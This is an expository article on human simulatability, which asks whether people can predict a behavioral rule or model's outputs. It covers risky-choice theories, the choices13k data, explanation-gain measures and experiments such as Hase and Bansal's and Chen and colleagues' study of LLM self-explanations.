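# Human simulatability as a test of whether a discovered behavioral rule is understood

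## What does it mean for a person to simulate a behavioral rule?

Human simulatability is how well a person can work out what a model or rule will output for a given input. Machine learning researchers use it to test whether people understand a model. They show someone the model, or an explanation of it, and ask for its output on a new case. The test is also useful in the study of human decisions, because computers can now search large records of people's choices and find rules that predict those choices better than the theories psychologists and economists wrote by hand. These rules may be formulas, short programs or trained neural networks. It is easy to check how accurate such a rule is, but harder to check whether anyone understands it, and asking people to use it is one way to try.

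### Choice problems and the theories people wrote

Most of this research concerns risky choice, in which people pick between gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities. A choice problem is a set of options put to a person, such as this pair:

- Option A: a 50% chance of $20, otherwise nothing.
- Option B: $9 for sure.

The oldest way to compare the two options is by expected value, which is the sum of each payoff times its probability. Option A comes to 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $0 = $10, and option B to $9. Over hundreds of rounds, someone who always took A would end up about a dollar a round ahead of someone who always took B.

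Many people would take the $9 anyway. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and a series of sure amounts, and used those choices to estimate how much cash each gamble was worth to them. The median student valued a 50% chance of $50 at $21, of $100 at $36, and of $200 at $76. These values are well below expected value, at 36% to 42% of the prize, and the ratio changed little as the prizes grew. If it also holds for a $20 prize, option A is worth between $7.20 and $8.40 to the median person, who would therefore take the $9. The difference is small enough that a group of people would split between the two options.

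Expected utility theory accounts for this by replacing dollar amounts with their utility, or subjective worth, while leaving the stated probabilities unchanged. If a second $10 adds less utility than the first, then $20 is worth less than twice as much as $10, and a sure $9 can be worth more than an even chance of $20.

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979, values gains and losses from a reference point, whereas the older theory valued a person's final wealth. It also gives losses more weight than gains of the same size. In the 1992 experiment, people accepted an even chance of winning or losing only when the possible win was about twice the possible loss. The theory also replaces each stated probability with a decision weight, which is higher than the stated probability for small chances and lower for moderate and large ones, so the 50% in option A counts for somewhat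 less than half. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimated parameters, the calculation favors the $9.

People differ, and the same person may choose differently on another occasion, so researchers want a theory to predict how likely each choice is. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, treat a theory of risky choice as a function that takes in two gambles and returns the probability that a decision-maker picks the first. Any such function is a choice model. Expected value, expected utility and prospect theory all become choice models once a theorist adds a step that turns values into probabilities. Usually the predicted probability moves further from 50% as the difference in value between the gambles grows, and one extra parameter sets how sharply it moves.

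### Fitting a model and testing it

Most choice models have free parameters, such as how sharply the utility curve bends. Researchers fit a model by adjusting these parameters until its predicted shares come close to the observed shares on one set of problems. Then they fix the parameters and score the model on problems they held back. Otherwise, a flexible model could score well just by fitting noise in the data.

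The common score is mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and observed choice rates over all the test problems. If 62 of 100 people took the $9 and the model predicted 70%, the error is 0.08 and its square is 0.0064. Peterson and colleagues also report a coarser measure, preference accuracy, which is how often the model predicts the option that most people chose.

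For a long time there was too little data to fit very flexible models. Influential papers rested on a few dozen choice problems, and the largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) changed this with choices13k, a dataset they introduced in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems, with about 16 people per problem. They drew the problems at random from a large computer-generated pool, so no theorist had picked them to make a point. Each participant completed 20 problems. In 16 of them, participants saw after each choice what both options had paid. They earned $0.75 plus 10% of their winnings from one problem chosen at random.

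A typical item is more complicated than the $20 gamble. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data, reprints one in which machine A loses $1 with 5% probability and pays $26 with 95%, while machine B pays $21 with 95% probability and $23 with 5%. Other items are as simple as the running example, such as the choice between a 50% chance of $2 and a sure $1 given in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025).

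The 2021 analysis by Peterson and colleagues used 9,831 problems, fitting models on about 9,000 and testing them on the rest. The dataset is still a standard benchmark. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) uses it to score formulas found by automated search, but includes only problems "without ambiguity", which show the participant every probability.

### What accuracy leaves open

A test score depends only on the predicted and observed shares, not on the form of the model. The formula search in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* produced a version of prospect theory with a preference accuracy of 82.4%. The version that Peterson and colleagues built from neural networks had reached 82.33%. The two scores are nearly the same, even though a person could copy the formula onto a card and the other model's curves are stored in network weights. Peterson and colleagues' most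 accurate model, a nearly unconstrained network, reached 84.81%, but they judged that it offered "limited psychological insight".

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that because standard metrics need only predictions and true answers, people who also ask for an interpretation must want something the metrics leave out. One of its examples is a model that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the records, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed less care, the pattern would disappear and patients with asthma would be in danger. A doctor who knew what the model had learned could foresee this, but not from the accuracy score alone.

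A scientist who studies behavior is usually missing some knowledge about people. Bourgin and colleagues hope that accurate models will point theorists toward unnoticed regularities in behavior, and they do not think prediction should be the only standard. A regularity that a network has learned is of little use to theorists if they cannot extract it.

### From reading a model to predicting it

Lipton treats simulatability as the strictest form of model transparency. A person should be able to hold the whole model in mind at once. More concretely, they should be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation needed for the prediction in a reasonable time.

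An invented rule for problems like the running pair shows what this asks for:

*If the sure amount is at least a third of the prize, 70% of people take it. Otherwise 30% do.*

To simulate the rule for a choice between a 50% chance of $20 and a sure $9, a person divides 20 by 3, gets about 6.67, sees that 9 is larger, and answers 70%. This takes a few seconds. The best network in the study by Bourgin and colleagues had just under 10,000 parameters. At ten seconds per parameter, a person would need more than a day to simulate it on one choice problem.

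Lipton admits that what counts as reasonable time is a matter of opinion, but he thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. He also doesn't call any family of models inherently simulatable, because a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Size can mean either the size of the whole model or the number of steps needed for a single case. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 endpoints needs only ten yes-or-no questions per case, so a person could simulate it on any single case without grasping the whole tree.

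His definition is still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts it and describes symbolic regression, the automated search for short formulas, as aiming at simulatability, on the grounds that a person can inspect a short expression directly. It is reasonable to hope that people can simulate short formulas, but a researcher can call a formula short without testing whether anyone can simulate it.

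*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes evaluations that rely on a formal proxy, such as how few terms a model has, from experiments with human participants. Two of the experiments it proposes are simulation tasks.

In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, "regardless of the true output". The explanation can be the model itself, and usually is when the rule is short enough to read. For example, a person who works out that the invented rule gives 70% for the running pair is doing forward simulation.

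Counterfactual simulation starts from a case whose output the person already knows. In the original version, the person must say what would have to change for the model to give some other output. For example, the person might be told that the invented rule gives 70% for the $9 and asked what would bring that down to 30%. Either raising the prize above $27 or cutting the sure amount below $6.67 would work. Changing the gamble's 50% chance of winning would have no effect, since the rule ignores probability. A person who answers "make the gamble more likely to pay" has a sensible idea of how people choose but misunderstands the rule.

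Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed this task by making the edit themselves and asking participants for the new output. If the prize rises to $30, for example, the correct answer is 30%, because $9 is less than a third of $30. They chose this form because it is easier to run at scale than asking participants to invent edits. Later work such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same form, and counterfactual simulation now usually means predicting the output after an edit.

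Later work uses "simulatable" somewhat more loosely than Lipton, who requires a person to follow the calculation. For Hase and Bansal, a model is simulatable when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs by any method. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the word for how well people predict a model's outputs from its explanations. Experiments can measure simulatability only in the looser sense, which makes it a matter of degree. This sense also counts correct predictions made for reasons unrelated to the model.

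### Three things a person might be predicting

This happens easily with a rule about human behavior. Someone who is shown the running pair and asked "what will happen?" might be answering at least three different questions: what the rule outputs, what people actually choose, or which option is correct, meaning it has the higher expected value.

The three answers can all differ on a single problem. The invented rule outputs 70% for the $9, the observed share might be 62%, and the correct option by expected value is the gamble. Small changes to the pair make the three answers agree or differ in other ways. The column on people's preferences takes the ratios of cash value to prize that Tversky and Kahneman measured and applies them to a $20 prize.

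| Choice problem | Output of the invented rule | What the median person probably prefers | Higher expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $20, or $9 for sure | 70% take the $9 | The $9 (gamble worth about $7 to $8) | The gamble ($10) |
| 50% chance of $20, or $6 for sure | 30% take the $6 | The gamble (worth about $7 to $8) | The gamble ($10) |
| 90% chance of $20, or $9 for sure | 70% take the $9 | The gamble (worth about $13 to $15) | The gamble ($18) |

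When the sure amount is $6, arithmetic, introspection and the rule all favor the gamble, so a participant who predicts that most people will take it could have used any of the three. The original pair distinguishes using the rule from calculating expected value, but a participant who asks "what would I do?" will probably still match the rule. Only the 90% gamble distinguishes knowledge of the rule from both alternatives. A participant who predicts that most people will choose a sure $9 over a 90% chance of $20 has almost certainly used the rule, because neither arithmetic nor introspection would suggest that answer. The rule is wrong about people in this case, but that does not matter for forward simulation, where the participant's task is to reproduce the rule's output, including its mistakes.

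A simpler form of this problem arises in experiments on ordinary classifiers. One of the models Hase and Bansal used sorted movie reviews into positive and negative, so a participant could confuse the model's output with the true label. They balanced the test items between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, so that guessing the true label would not help. In choice research, the equivalent of the true label is what people chose, and participants may also be tempted to answer with the option that has the highest expected value.

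Behavioral rules pose a further difficulty that movie reviews do not, because the participant belongs to the population the rule describes. Someone who has never seen the rule can use their own preferences to estimate fairly well what other people will choose, and the more accurate the rule is, the more often that estimate will match its output. Participants can therefore most easily appear to understand the rules that predict people best, which are also the rules most worth understanding.

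## How is a simulation test run and scored?

In a simulation test, one group of people studies the behavioral rule and a comparable group does not. Both groups then predict the rule's output for the same new choice problems. The comparison is needed because people can match the output of a rule they have never seen, so a single score means little on its own. The difference between the two groups' scores estimates how much studying the rule improved people's predictions.

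### Running the test

The researcher first specifies the rule and its domain, the choice problems it is supposed to cover. Under the invented rule from the last section, 70% of people take a sure amount if it is worth at least a third of the prize. This rule applies only to problems with one prize and one sure amount, so its test cannot include choices between two machines that both pay at random.

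The researcher also has to decide what counts as a right answer. For a written formula, it is the formula's output. But people often study a simplified account of a larger model, and then the researcher can score their predictions against either the model or the account. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) includes this distinction in its formal statement of the task. Someone who perfectly applies a one-sentence summary of a neural network will still mispredict the network's output wherever the summary is wrong.

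A score depends on who takes the test as well as on the rule, since statisticians and schoolchildren will not do equally well with the same formula. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,250 people online to predict 25 algorithms that rank social media posts. They used a power analysis to set a minimum of 100 people for each category of algorithm, enough to detect accuracy 10 percentage points above a coin flip with 95% probability. Measuring an explanation gain takes more people, because the researcher also has to estimate the baseline.

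Study time and permitted aids can change the result a lot. Some tests take the rule away before the questions start, which makes them partly tests of memory, whereas under Lipton's idea of simulatability, the person can work from the parameters. A formula with five decimal parameters might be easy to apply with a calculator and the formula on a card, but nearly impossible to apply from memory, so any report of a score should include these conditions.

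Participants may also practice before the test. In the study by Popowski and colleagues, they did this without ever reading a rule. They looked at a feed with an algorithm's highest-ranked posts at the top and some of its lowest-ranked posts at the bottom. They then guessed which of two posts the algorithm would rank higher and learned after each guess whether they were right. They got no feedback during the test, because it would have continued to teach them.

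The test items should be new, because a participant can answer a repeated example from memory. The instructions should clearly state whose answer the participant is predicting. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* called its language model a "robot" and told participants to predict the robot's answer, whatever they believed. Even with clear instructions, some participants answer for themselves. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Can't We Accurately Predict Others' Decisions?*, asked 69 students to predict other students' choices between gambles and sure amounts. When asked afterwards, five said they had been choosing for themselves. Any test of a choice rule could include this check, which takes one question.

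### Comprehensibility and explanation gain

The formal measures come from researchers who teach people machine-learned logic programs. The basic measure is modeled on the school reading test, in which a child reads a passage and then answers questions about it. People from a population S briefly study a program P and then, without seeing it again, use it to classify new material drawn at random from its domain. Their mean accuracy is the comprehensibility of P for S, written C(S, P). A second measure, inspection time, is how long they spend studying P.

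C(S, P) has no baseline in it. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, added one by subtracting what people achieve without the explanation. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write the difference as

E_ex = τ_ex − τ_h

where τ_ex is the mean performance of people who studied the machine's explanation and τ_h is the mean performance of a separate random group who studied only examples. A positive E_ex means the explanation helped. A negative one means people would have done better working from the examples, which does happen in the experiments that teach people machine-found rules. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) suggests a two-sample t-test to check that the difference isn't chance, and calls the explanation neither beneficial nor harmful if the test finds nothing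 significant.

E_ex is the explanation gain. When the rule is about behavior, what E_ex measures depends on what the untaught group sees. If they study choice problems with the rule's outputs printed beside them, the gain measures what stating the rule adds to the examples. If they see nothing, the gain also includes whatever people would have learned from examples alone, and will usually be larger.

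A simulation test has to score answers against the rule's predictions. Ai and colleagues score people on the task itself, such as finding the winning move in a game, which is equivalent if the machine has learned a correct strategy. But no choice rule predicts people's choices perfectly, so a participant who correctly predicts what people do will sometimes contradict the rule, and the test has to mark that answer wrong.

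A researcher can also test the same people before and after they see the explanation. This removes the effect of differences between individuals, but scores can rise even without the explanation, because people improve with practice and those who scored unusually low the first time tend to score higher the second time. The 2020 experiment by Ai and colleagues combined this method with a comparison between groups. Each group answered 15 questions before training and 15 rotated or flipped versions afterwards, and only one group received explanations in between.

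### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal used the before-and-after comparison, and their 2020 design is still a good one to copy. They worked with neural networks for two tasks. One was to label excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other was to predict from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The networks were right about 81% and 83% of the time. Participants received one of five kinds of explanation:

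- LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behavior around one input and lists the features with the most weight.
- Anchor finds a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the network very probably keeps its prediction.
- Prototype is a network of its own that classifies a case by its closest stored example, and shows that example.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that leads from the input to one with the opposite prediction.
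- Composite combines the other four.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases with the true labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, its label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input, then predicted the model's output for the edited version. They did this once without explanations and once with an explanation of the original prediction.

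Four controls set the experiment apart from earlier ones. First, participants never saw an explanation of a test item. LIME's output includes the model's predicted probability, so seeing it for a test item would have revealed the answer, and three earlier studies had used the same cases for explanation and testing. Second, participants made a first round of predictions after seeing the same examples without explanations, which gave a baseline. Third, the test items included equal numbers of the model's true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so always guessing the true label would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, half the edits left the model's prediction unchanged. Fourth, participants had to answer every item. If they could skip items, an explanation that covered only a few cases would look better than it was.

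The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten came back for a second dataset and method, and after exclusions there were 39 completed tests and 2,166 responses. The table gives the baseline accuracy and the change in percentage points after explanations, with the same responses grouped first by type of data and then by type of test.

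| | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only the two changes in bold reached statistical significance (p = 0.014 for LIME and 0.032 for Prototype). The table has 20 estimates, so on average one would pass the 5% threshold even if no explanation had any effect, which makes this fairly weak evidence for either method. The results are also weak evidence against the other methods, because the 95% intervals extend roughly 8 to 13 points either side of each estimate, and a real five-point gain could easily have gone undetected.

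Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict how useful the explanations were. For text, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for tabular data was almost the same. Composite explanations had one of the highest average ratings for tabular data, 5.10, but raised accuracy there by only a third of a point. Hase and Bansal note that these results do not show there is no relationship, but they are a good reason not to use ratings in place of a test.

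Later experiments had similar results. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, the 28 participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 when they saw explanations, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In the 2025 experiment by Ai and colleagues, language-model judges preferred machine-written explanations to handcrafted ones, but people who studied the machine-written ones did no better than people who taught themselves.

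Some of the difficulty in Hase and Bansal's test had little to do with the models. Participants could not look back at the 16 examples while predicting, and some said it was hard to remember what they had learned. The edited reviews could also be very odd, such as one that described a film as "vibrant with devoid events".

### The own-choice shortcut

Balancing the model's errors is harder for a choice rule. The most accurate network that Peterson and colleagues trained predicted the majority's choice on about 85% of problems, so in a random sample of 40 it would be wrong on about six. A researcher who wanted 20 errors would have to find 14 more. The majority's choice is also the wrong benchmark for this balancing, because participants don't know what the majority chose. They have to estimate it, most easily by asking themselves what they would choose.

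*Deciding to simulate* (Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth, 2026) provides good evidence that people predict others' choices by consulting their own reactions. Participants first made a long run of choices for themselves. One group saw mostly gambles with high chances of winning, and the other saw mostly gambles with low chances. Both groups then predicted whether an average person would accept gambles with middling chances. The group used to poor odds predicted more acceptance, as expected if middling gambles now looked good to them and they were consulting their own reactions.

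People who took more risks also predicted more risk-taking by the average person, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.29 in the two groups. For an agent whom the experimenters described as risk-seeking, the correlations were close to zero. So people can put their own preferences aside when the target is plainly unusual, but a rule fitted to a whole population describes behavior much closer to the average person's.

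Telling people that the target is a machine does little to stop them from basing predictions on their own choices. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 people to make nine economic decisions, including how much to wager on a gamble, and then to predict the average answer of the language model GPT-4o when it decided for a user. Predictions within 10% of the right answer earned a bonus. On every problem, the average prediction was closer to what the participants had chosen than to what GPT-4o chose, and individuals leaned toward their own choices. When 300 new people predicted other participants' decisions, they leaned toward their own choices about as much, but their predictions were much more accurate. Whether this habit raises or lowers a score therefore depends on how much the target resembles people, as a good choice model does.

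Popowski and colleagues argue that people can predict an algorithm of any complexity if it tracks a single familiar idea and applies that idea as they would themselves. Their participants did best with algorithms that met these conditions, including one that used a deep learning model to rank posts by severe toxicity. By the same reasoning, people might predict a neural network that accurately models human choices quite well while knowing nothing about its weights. This was not a problem for Popowski and colleagues, who were interested in prediction for its own sake, but a researcher who wants to know whether people have learned a rule needs some way to exclude the possibility that they predicted well without learning it.

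Ai and colleagues faced a similar problem in 2020. They wanted to teach a strategy for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), but many people already play it perfectly and could not have improved. So they disguised it as a game about capturing islands and resources, with the same underlying structure. A researcher could try to disguise a choice rule by replacing the prize and the sure amount with the letters A and B. Nobody has preferences about letters, so the shortcut would disappear, but the test would then measure arithmetic instead of whether people can apply the rule to choices. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) discusses a different shortcut, available to language models that stand in for human participants.

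### Diagnostic items

A better remedy is to include enough items on which the shortcut fails. An item is diagnostic if the rule's output differs from what people would guess without the rule. For example, the invented rule predicts that 70% of people prefer a sure $9 to a 90% chance of $20. This item is diagnostic because the prediction is wrong about people.

An item can also be diagnostic because the rule is right and intuition is wrong, and theorists should care most about these items. An experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests where to find some. Students chose between a gamble and a sure amount equal to its expected value. When the chance of a gain was below 50%, they took the gamble 58% of the time, but the students predicting their choices expected only 47%. A rule that captured this would predict that most people gamble, while an untaught participant would lean slightly toward predicting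 the sure amount.

To find diagnostic items, a researcher can ask a pilot group to guess the outputs and keep the items that the group mostly gets wrong. The untaught baseline should then come from new people. Some items will look hard only because the pilot group happened to do badly on them, so reusing that group's answers would make the baseline too low and the gain too high.

The following example is hypothetical. A test has 40 items with two possible answers each, and 8 of the items are diagnostic. Untaught people match the rule on 78% of all items, and taught people on 86%. On the diagnostic items, untaught people match it 25% of the time and taught people 60%. The last column divides the actual gain by the possible gain, which is 100% minus the untaught score. The bottom row is calculated from the other two.

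| Items | Untaught | Taught | Gain (points) | Possible gain (points) | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 78% | 86% | 8 | 22 | 36% |
| 8 diagnostic | 25% | 60% | 35 | 75 | 47% |
| Other 32 | 91.25% | 92.5% | 1.25 | 8.75 | 14% |

People who had never seen the rule averaged 31.2 matches out of 40 (78%), and teaching raised the average to 34.4 (86%). Of those 3.2 extra matches, 2.8 came from the 8 diagnostic items, so the other 32 items provide very little evidence of whether anyone learned the rule.

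The overall gain also depends on the share of items that are diagnostic. If only 2 of the 40 items had been diagnostic, the same people with the same knowledge would have gained about 3 points. With 20 diagnostic items, they would have gained about 18. Two studies that report gains of 3 and 18 points may therefore have taught their rules equally well, and a reader can't tell unless the studies report results on diagnostic items separately.

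The 35-point gain on diagnostic items doesn't by itself show that people understood the rule. Untaught people score below 50% on these items because their intuition points to the wrong answer. Someone who learned only to distrust that intuition and flipped a coin would score 50%, a gain of 25 points, and someone who always gave the opposite of their own guess would score about 75%. The ordinary items help detect these strategies, because a coin-flipper would match only half of them and someone who reversed every guess would match fewer than one in ten, while the taught group matched 92.5%. Still, the taught group's 60% on diagnostic items is not far above chance, and the average doesn't show whether everyone learned part of the rule or a few people learned all of it. Individual scores would help, although they would be rough with only 8 items each.

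The same idea applies to counterfactual simulation. Because the invented rule ignores probability, changing the gamble's chance of winning distinguishes predictions based on the rule from those based on intuition. Changing the sure amount from $9 to $6 does this much less well, because the rule and intuition shift predictions in the same direction.

### When the rule gives a choice rate

The example treated each answer as right or wrong, but a choice model returns a probability. A researcher can still ask only which option the rule predicts most people will take. This is easy to score, but it treats a predicted 51% and a predicted 95% as the same answer. The researcher can instead ask for the predicted percentage and score the answer by its absolute or squared difference from the rule's output.

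*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) used squared error to score a related task. Laypeople and experts predicted how well groups would do in 20 versions of a game about contributing to a shared fund, and the researchers told them the scoring method in advance. The laypeople could earn up to $0.50 per prediction for accuracy. Both groups were predicting human behavior, which researchers can only estimate from a sample. In the choices13k data collected by Bourgin and colleagues, for example, which average fewer than 20 judgments per problem, an observed choice rate near 60% has a standard error of about 11 points. The answer key in a simulation test is exact because a rule's output has no sampling error.

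He and colleagues instead paid for any answer within 10% of the target. This kind of scoring is easy to explain, but it treats a near miss the same as a large error.

The choice of distance measure can change which participant appears to understand the rule better. The invented rule outputs either 70% or 30%. Suppose one participant has learned nothing and always answers 50%, while another knows the two possible outputs but picks the wrong one on 40% of items. The first is always off by 0.20, for a mean squared error of 0.04. The second is off by 0.40 on 40% of items, for a mean squared error of 0.064. The first participant therefore scores better on squared error, but the second scores better on mean absolute error, at 0.16 against 0.20.

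This matters because untaught people do hedge. Sun and colleagues tested four conditions, covering small and large chances of gains and losses, and in all four the average prediction was closer to 50% than the actual choice rate was. *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others' Preferences Under Risk* (Faro and Rottenstreich, 2006) reported the same tendency in four earlier studies, where people usually knew which way others leaned but underestimated how strongly. Squared error penalizes such answers lightly, so it can make the untaught baseline look good and the gain from the explanation look small.

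With either distance, the gain is the untaught group's average error minus the taught group's, and the share of possible gain is that difference divided by the untaught group's error. If teaching cuts the mean absolute error from 0.15 to 0.09, the gain is 0.06, or 40% of the possible gain. With this scoring, an item can be diagnostic even when everyone knows which option is more popular. If the rule predicts that 95% of people will take the sure amount and untaught people guess 70%, they identify the more popular option but are still off by 25 percentage points.

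## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Explanations sometimes help people predict what a model will do, but the gains are usually small. The most reliable gains come from showing people a short model in full. The main experiments used models that price apartments, classify pictures or answer general-knowledge questions, not models of human choice. Still, they varied things that matter for any discovered rule, such as its size, how much of it people see and which cases they have to predict.

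### Small models shown in full

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 people, recruited online through Prolific, run decision trees, logistic regressions and tiny neural networks by hand. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Each unit in the neural networks did a similar calculation.

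Participants saw the whole model, either as a chart or as a worksheet with blanks for the intermediate results, and worked out whether its output was yes or no (forward simulation). They then predicted the output after a small change to the input, without new blanks to fill in (counterfactual simulation).

The inputs were bare numbers, such as a = −80 and b = 200, so knowledge of the world was no help. Half of the correct outputs were yes, and half of the changes flipped the output, so guessing would score 50% on either task. The table gives the results for the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

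| | Original input | Changed input | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Participants did better than guessing on every task except predicting the neural network's output for changed inputs. But their scores were low, given that they had the entire model in front of them and only had to follow it. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants never understood the two tasks that required arithmetic.

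Correct answers don't show much understanding here either. The last step of the logistic regression worksheet was to calculate 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answer yes if the result was above 0.5. Anyone who understood the formula could have skipped the calculation and answered yes whenever the total was positive. Someone who typed the whole expression into a search engine, as the instructions suggested, would get the same score.

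Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model. The count can vary within a single model. In their example, a decision tree uses 17 operations for one input and 32 for another, which follows a longer path. People took longer as the count rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network. Decision trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. The logistic regressions and the neural networks had no operation counts in common, so the experiment can't show whether the networks were harder because of their size or for some other reason.

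In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) varied the number of features in a model separately from whether people could see its weights. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, a linear regression estimated the prices of New York apartments by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Some participants saw a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one with eight. Within each group, half saw the weights and half saw only the model's predictions. The researchers built the two models to give the same predictions for the typical apartments in the test, so only the presentation differed.

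Everyone first studied ten apartments with the model's predictions and the actual prices, then guessed what the model would predict for new ones. The people who saw no weights are therefore the baseline. The table shows the average distance between people's guesses and the model's predictions.

| | Weights shown | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | $132,000 | $206,000 |
| Eight features | $261,000 | $239,000 |

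Showing the weights of the two-feature model reduced the error by $74,000, or 36%. Showing eight weights did not help, and the people who saw them had the largest errors of the four groups. The groups ranked in the same order in a second experiment, with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth.

Anyone who saw the eight weights could have calculated the prediction, so the large errors suggest that most people estimated instead. Showing the weights made the eight-feature model fully transparent, but people predicted it better when they had only examples.

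### Explanations of models too large to read

Nobody can work through the weights of a large neural network, so researchers give people simpler explanations of what it does. Hase and Bansal's study had 32 participants, too few to settle whether such explanations help people predict a model's output. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) reports a study of 1,150 people that tested heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced an image classifier. Some participants studied pictures with heat maps, then predicted the classifier's output for new pictures without them. Others studied the pictures with no heat map or with an uninformative one. The uninformative map controls for the possibility that any highlighting makes people look more carefully.

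Heat maps improved people's predictions of a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves and of one that identified leaves. The husky classifier had a bias, and the leaves were too difficult for untrained people to classify themselves, so in both cases people could learn something they probably would not have guessed. Heat maps did not help with classifiers of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, where the aim was to understand the model's mistakes. Formal measures of faithfulness, which estimate how well a heat map reflects what the classifier used, did not predict which heat maps would help people.

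Language models can also explain their answers in words. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes, and explained that bacon is pork and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca too, but it said that it isn't. The explanation sounded sensible but gave the reader a false idea of how the model would behave.

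Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens. For each explanation, a language model wrote several follow-up questions. People then inferred from the explanation how the model would answer each one, using common sense to fill gaps, and set aside any question for which the explanation implied no answer. Two measures describe the remaining questions:

- **Simulation precision** is the share of these questions on which the person's inference matches the model's actual answer.
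- **Simulation generality** is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions.

Suppose the BLT explanation has five follow-up questions, one of them about camels. The explanation implies nothing about camels, so that question doesn't count. If GPT-4's answers match people's inferences on three of the other four, precision is 75%.

Generality depends on how varied the questions are. One of the similarity measures divides the number of words two questions share by the number of different words across the two, ignoring common ones such as "is" and "to". Questions asking whether it is "hard to find pork belly in Casablanca" and "hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca" contain six different words, three of them shared. The similarity is 0.5, and if these were the only two questions, generality would also be 0.5. An explanation that people never eat meat would apply to a wider range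 of questions and so have higher generality, but it would be false. In the experiments, generality had almost no correlation with precision.

Chen and colleagues had people make these inferences for StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. Precision averaged about 80% and was a few points higher for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. It differed little between explanations the model wrote before answering (chain of thought) and those it wrote afterwards to justify its answer (post-hoc explanations).

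The 80% is hard to interpret because nobody made predictions without the explanations. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If the follow-ups were about as difficult, a knowledgeable person who ignored the explanations and gave the true answers would have matched the models almost as often. The explanations did influence what people inferred, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model defend the answer it had not chosen. That result shows that misleading explanations make predictions worse, but ordinary ones might still add little to what people could guess without them.

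People also rated the explanations for factual correctness and logical coherence. These ratings hardly correlated with precision (0.01). Different raters' scores correlated at 0.39, so noisy ratings can't fully explain the result. As with Hase and Bansal's participants, people's opinion of an explanation was a poor guide to whether it would help them predict the model.

### Self-explanations against a baseline

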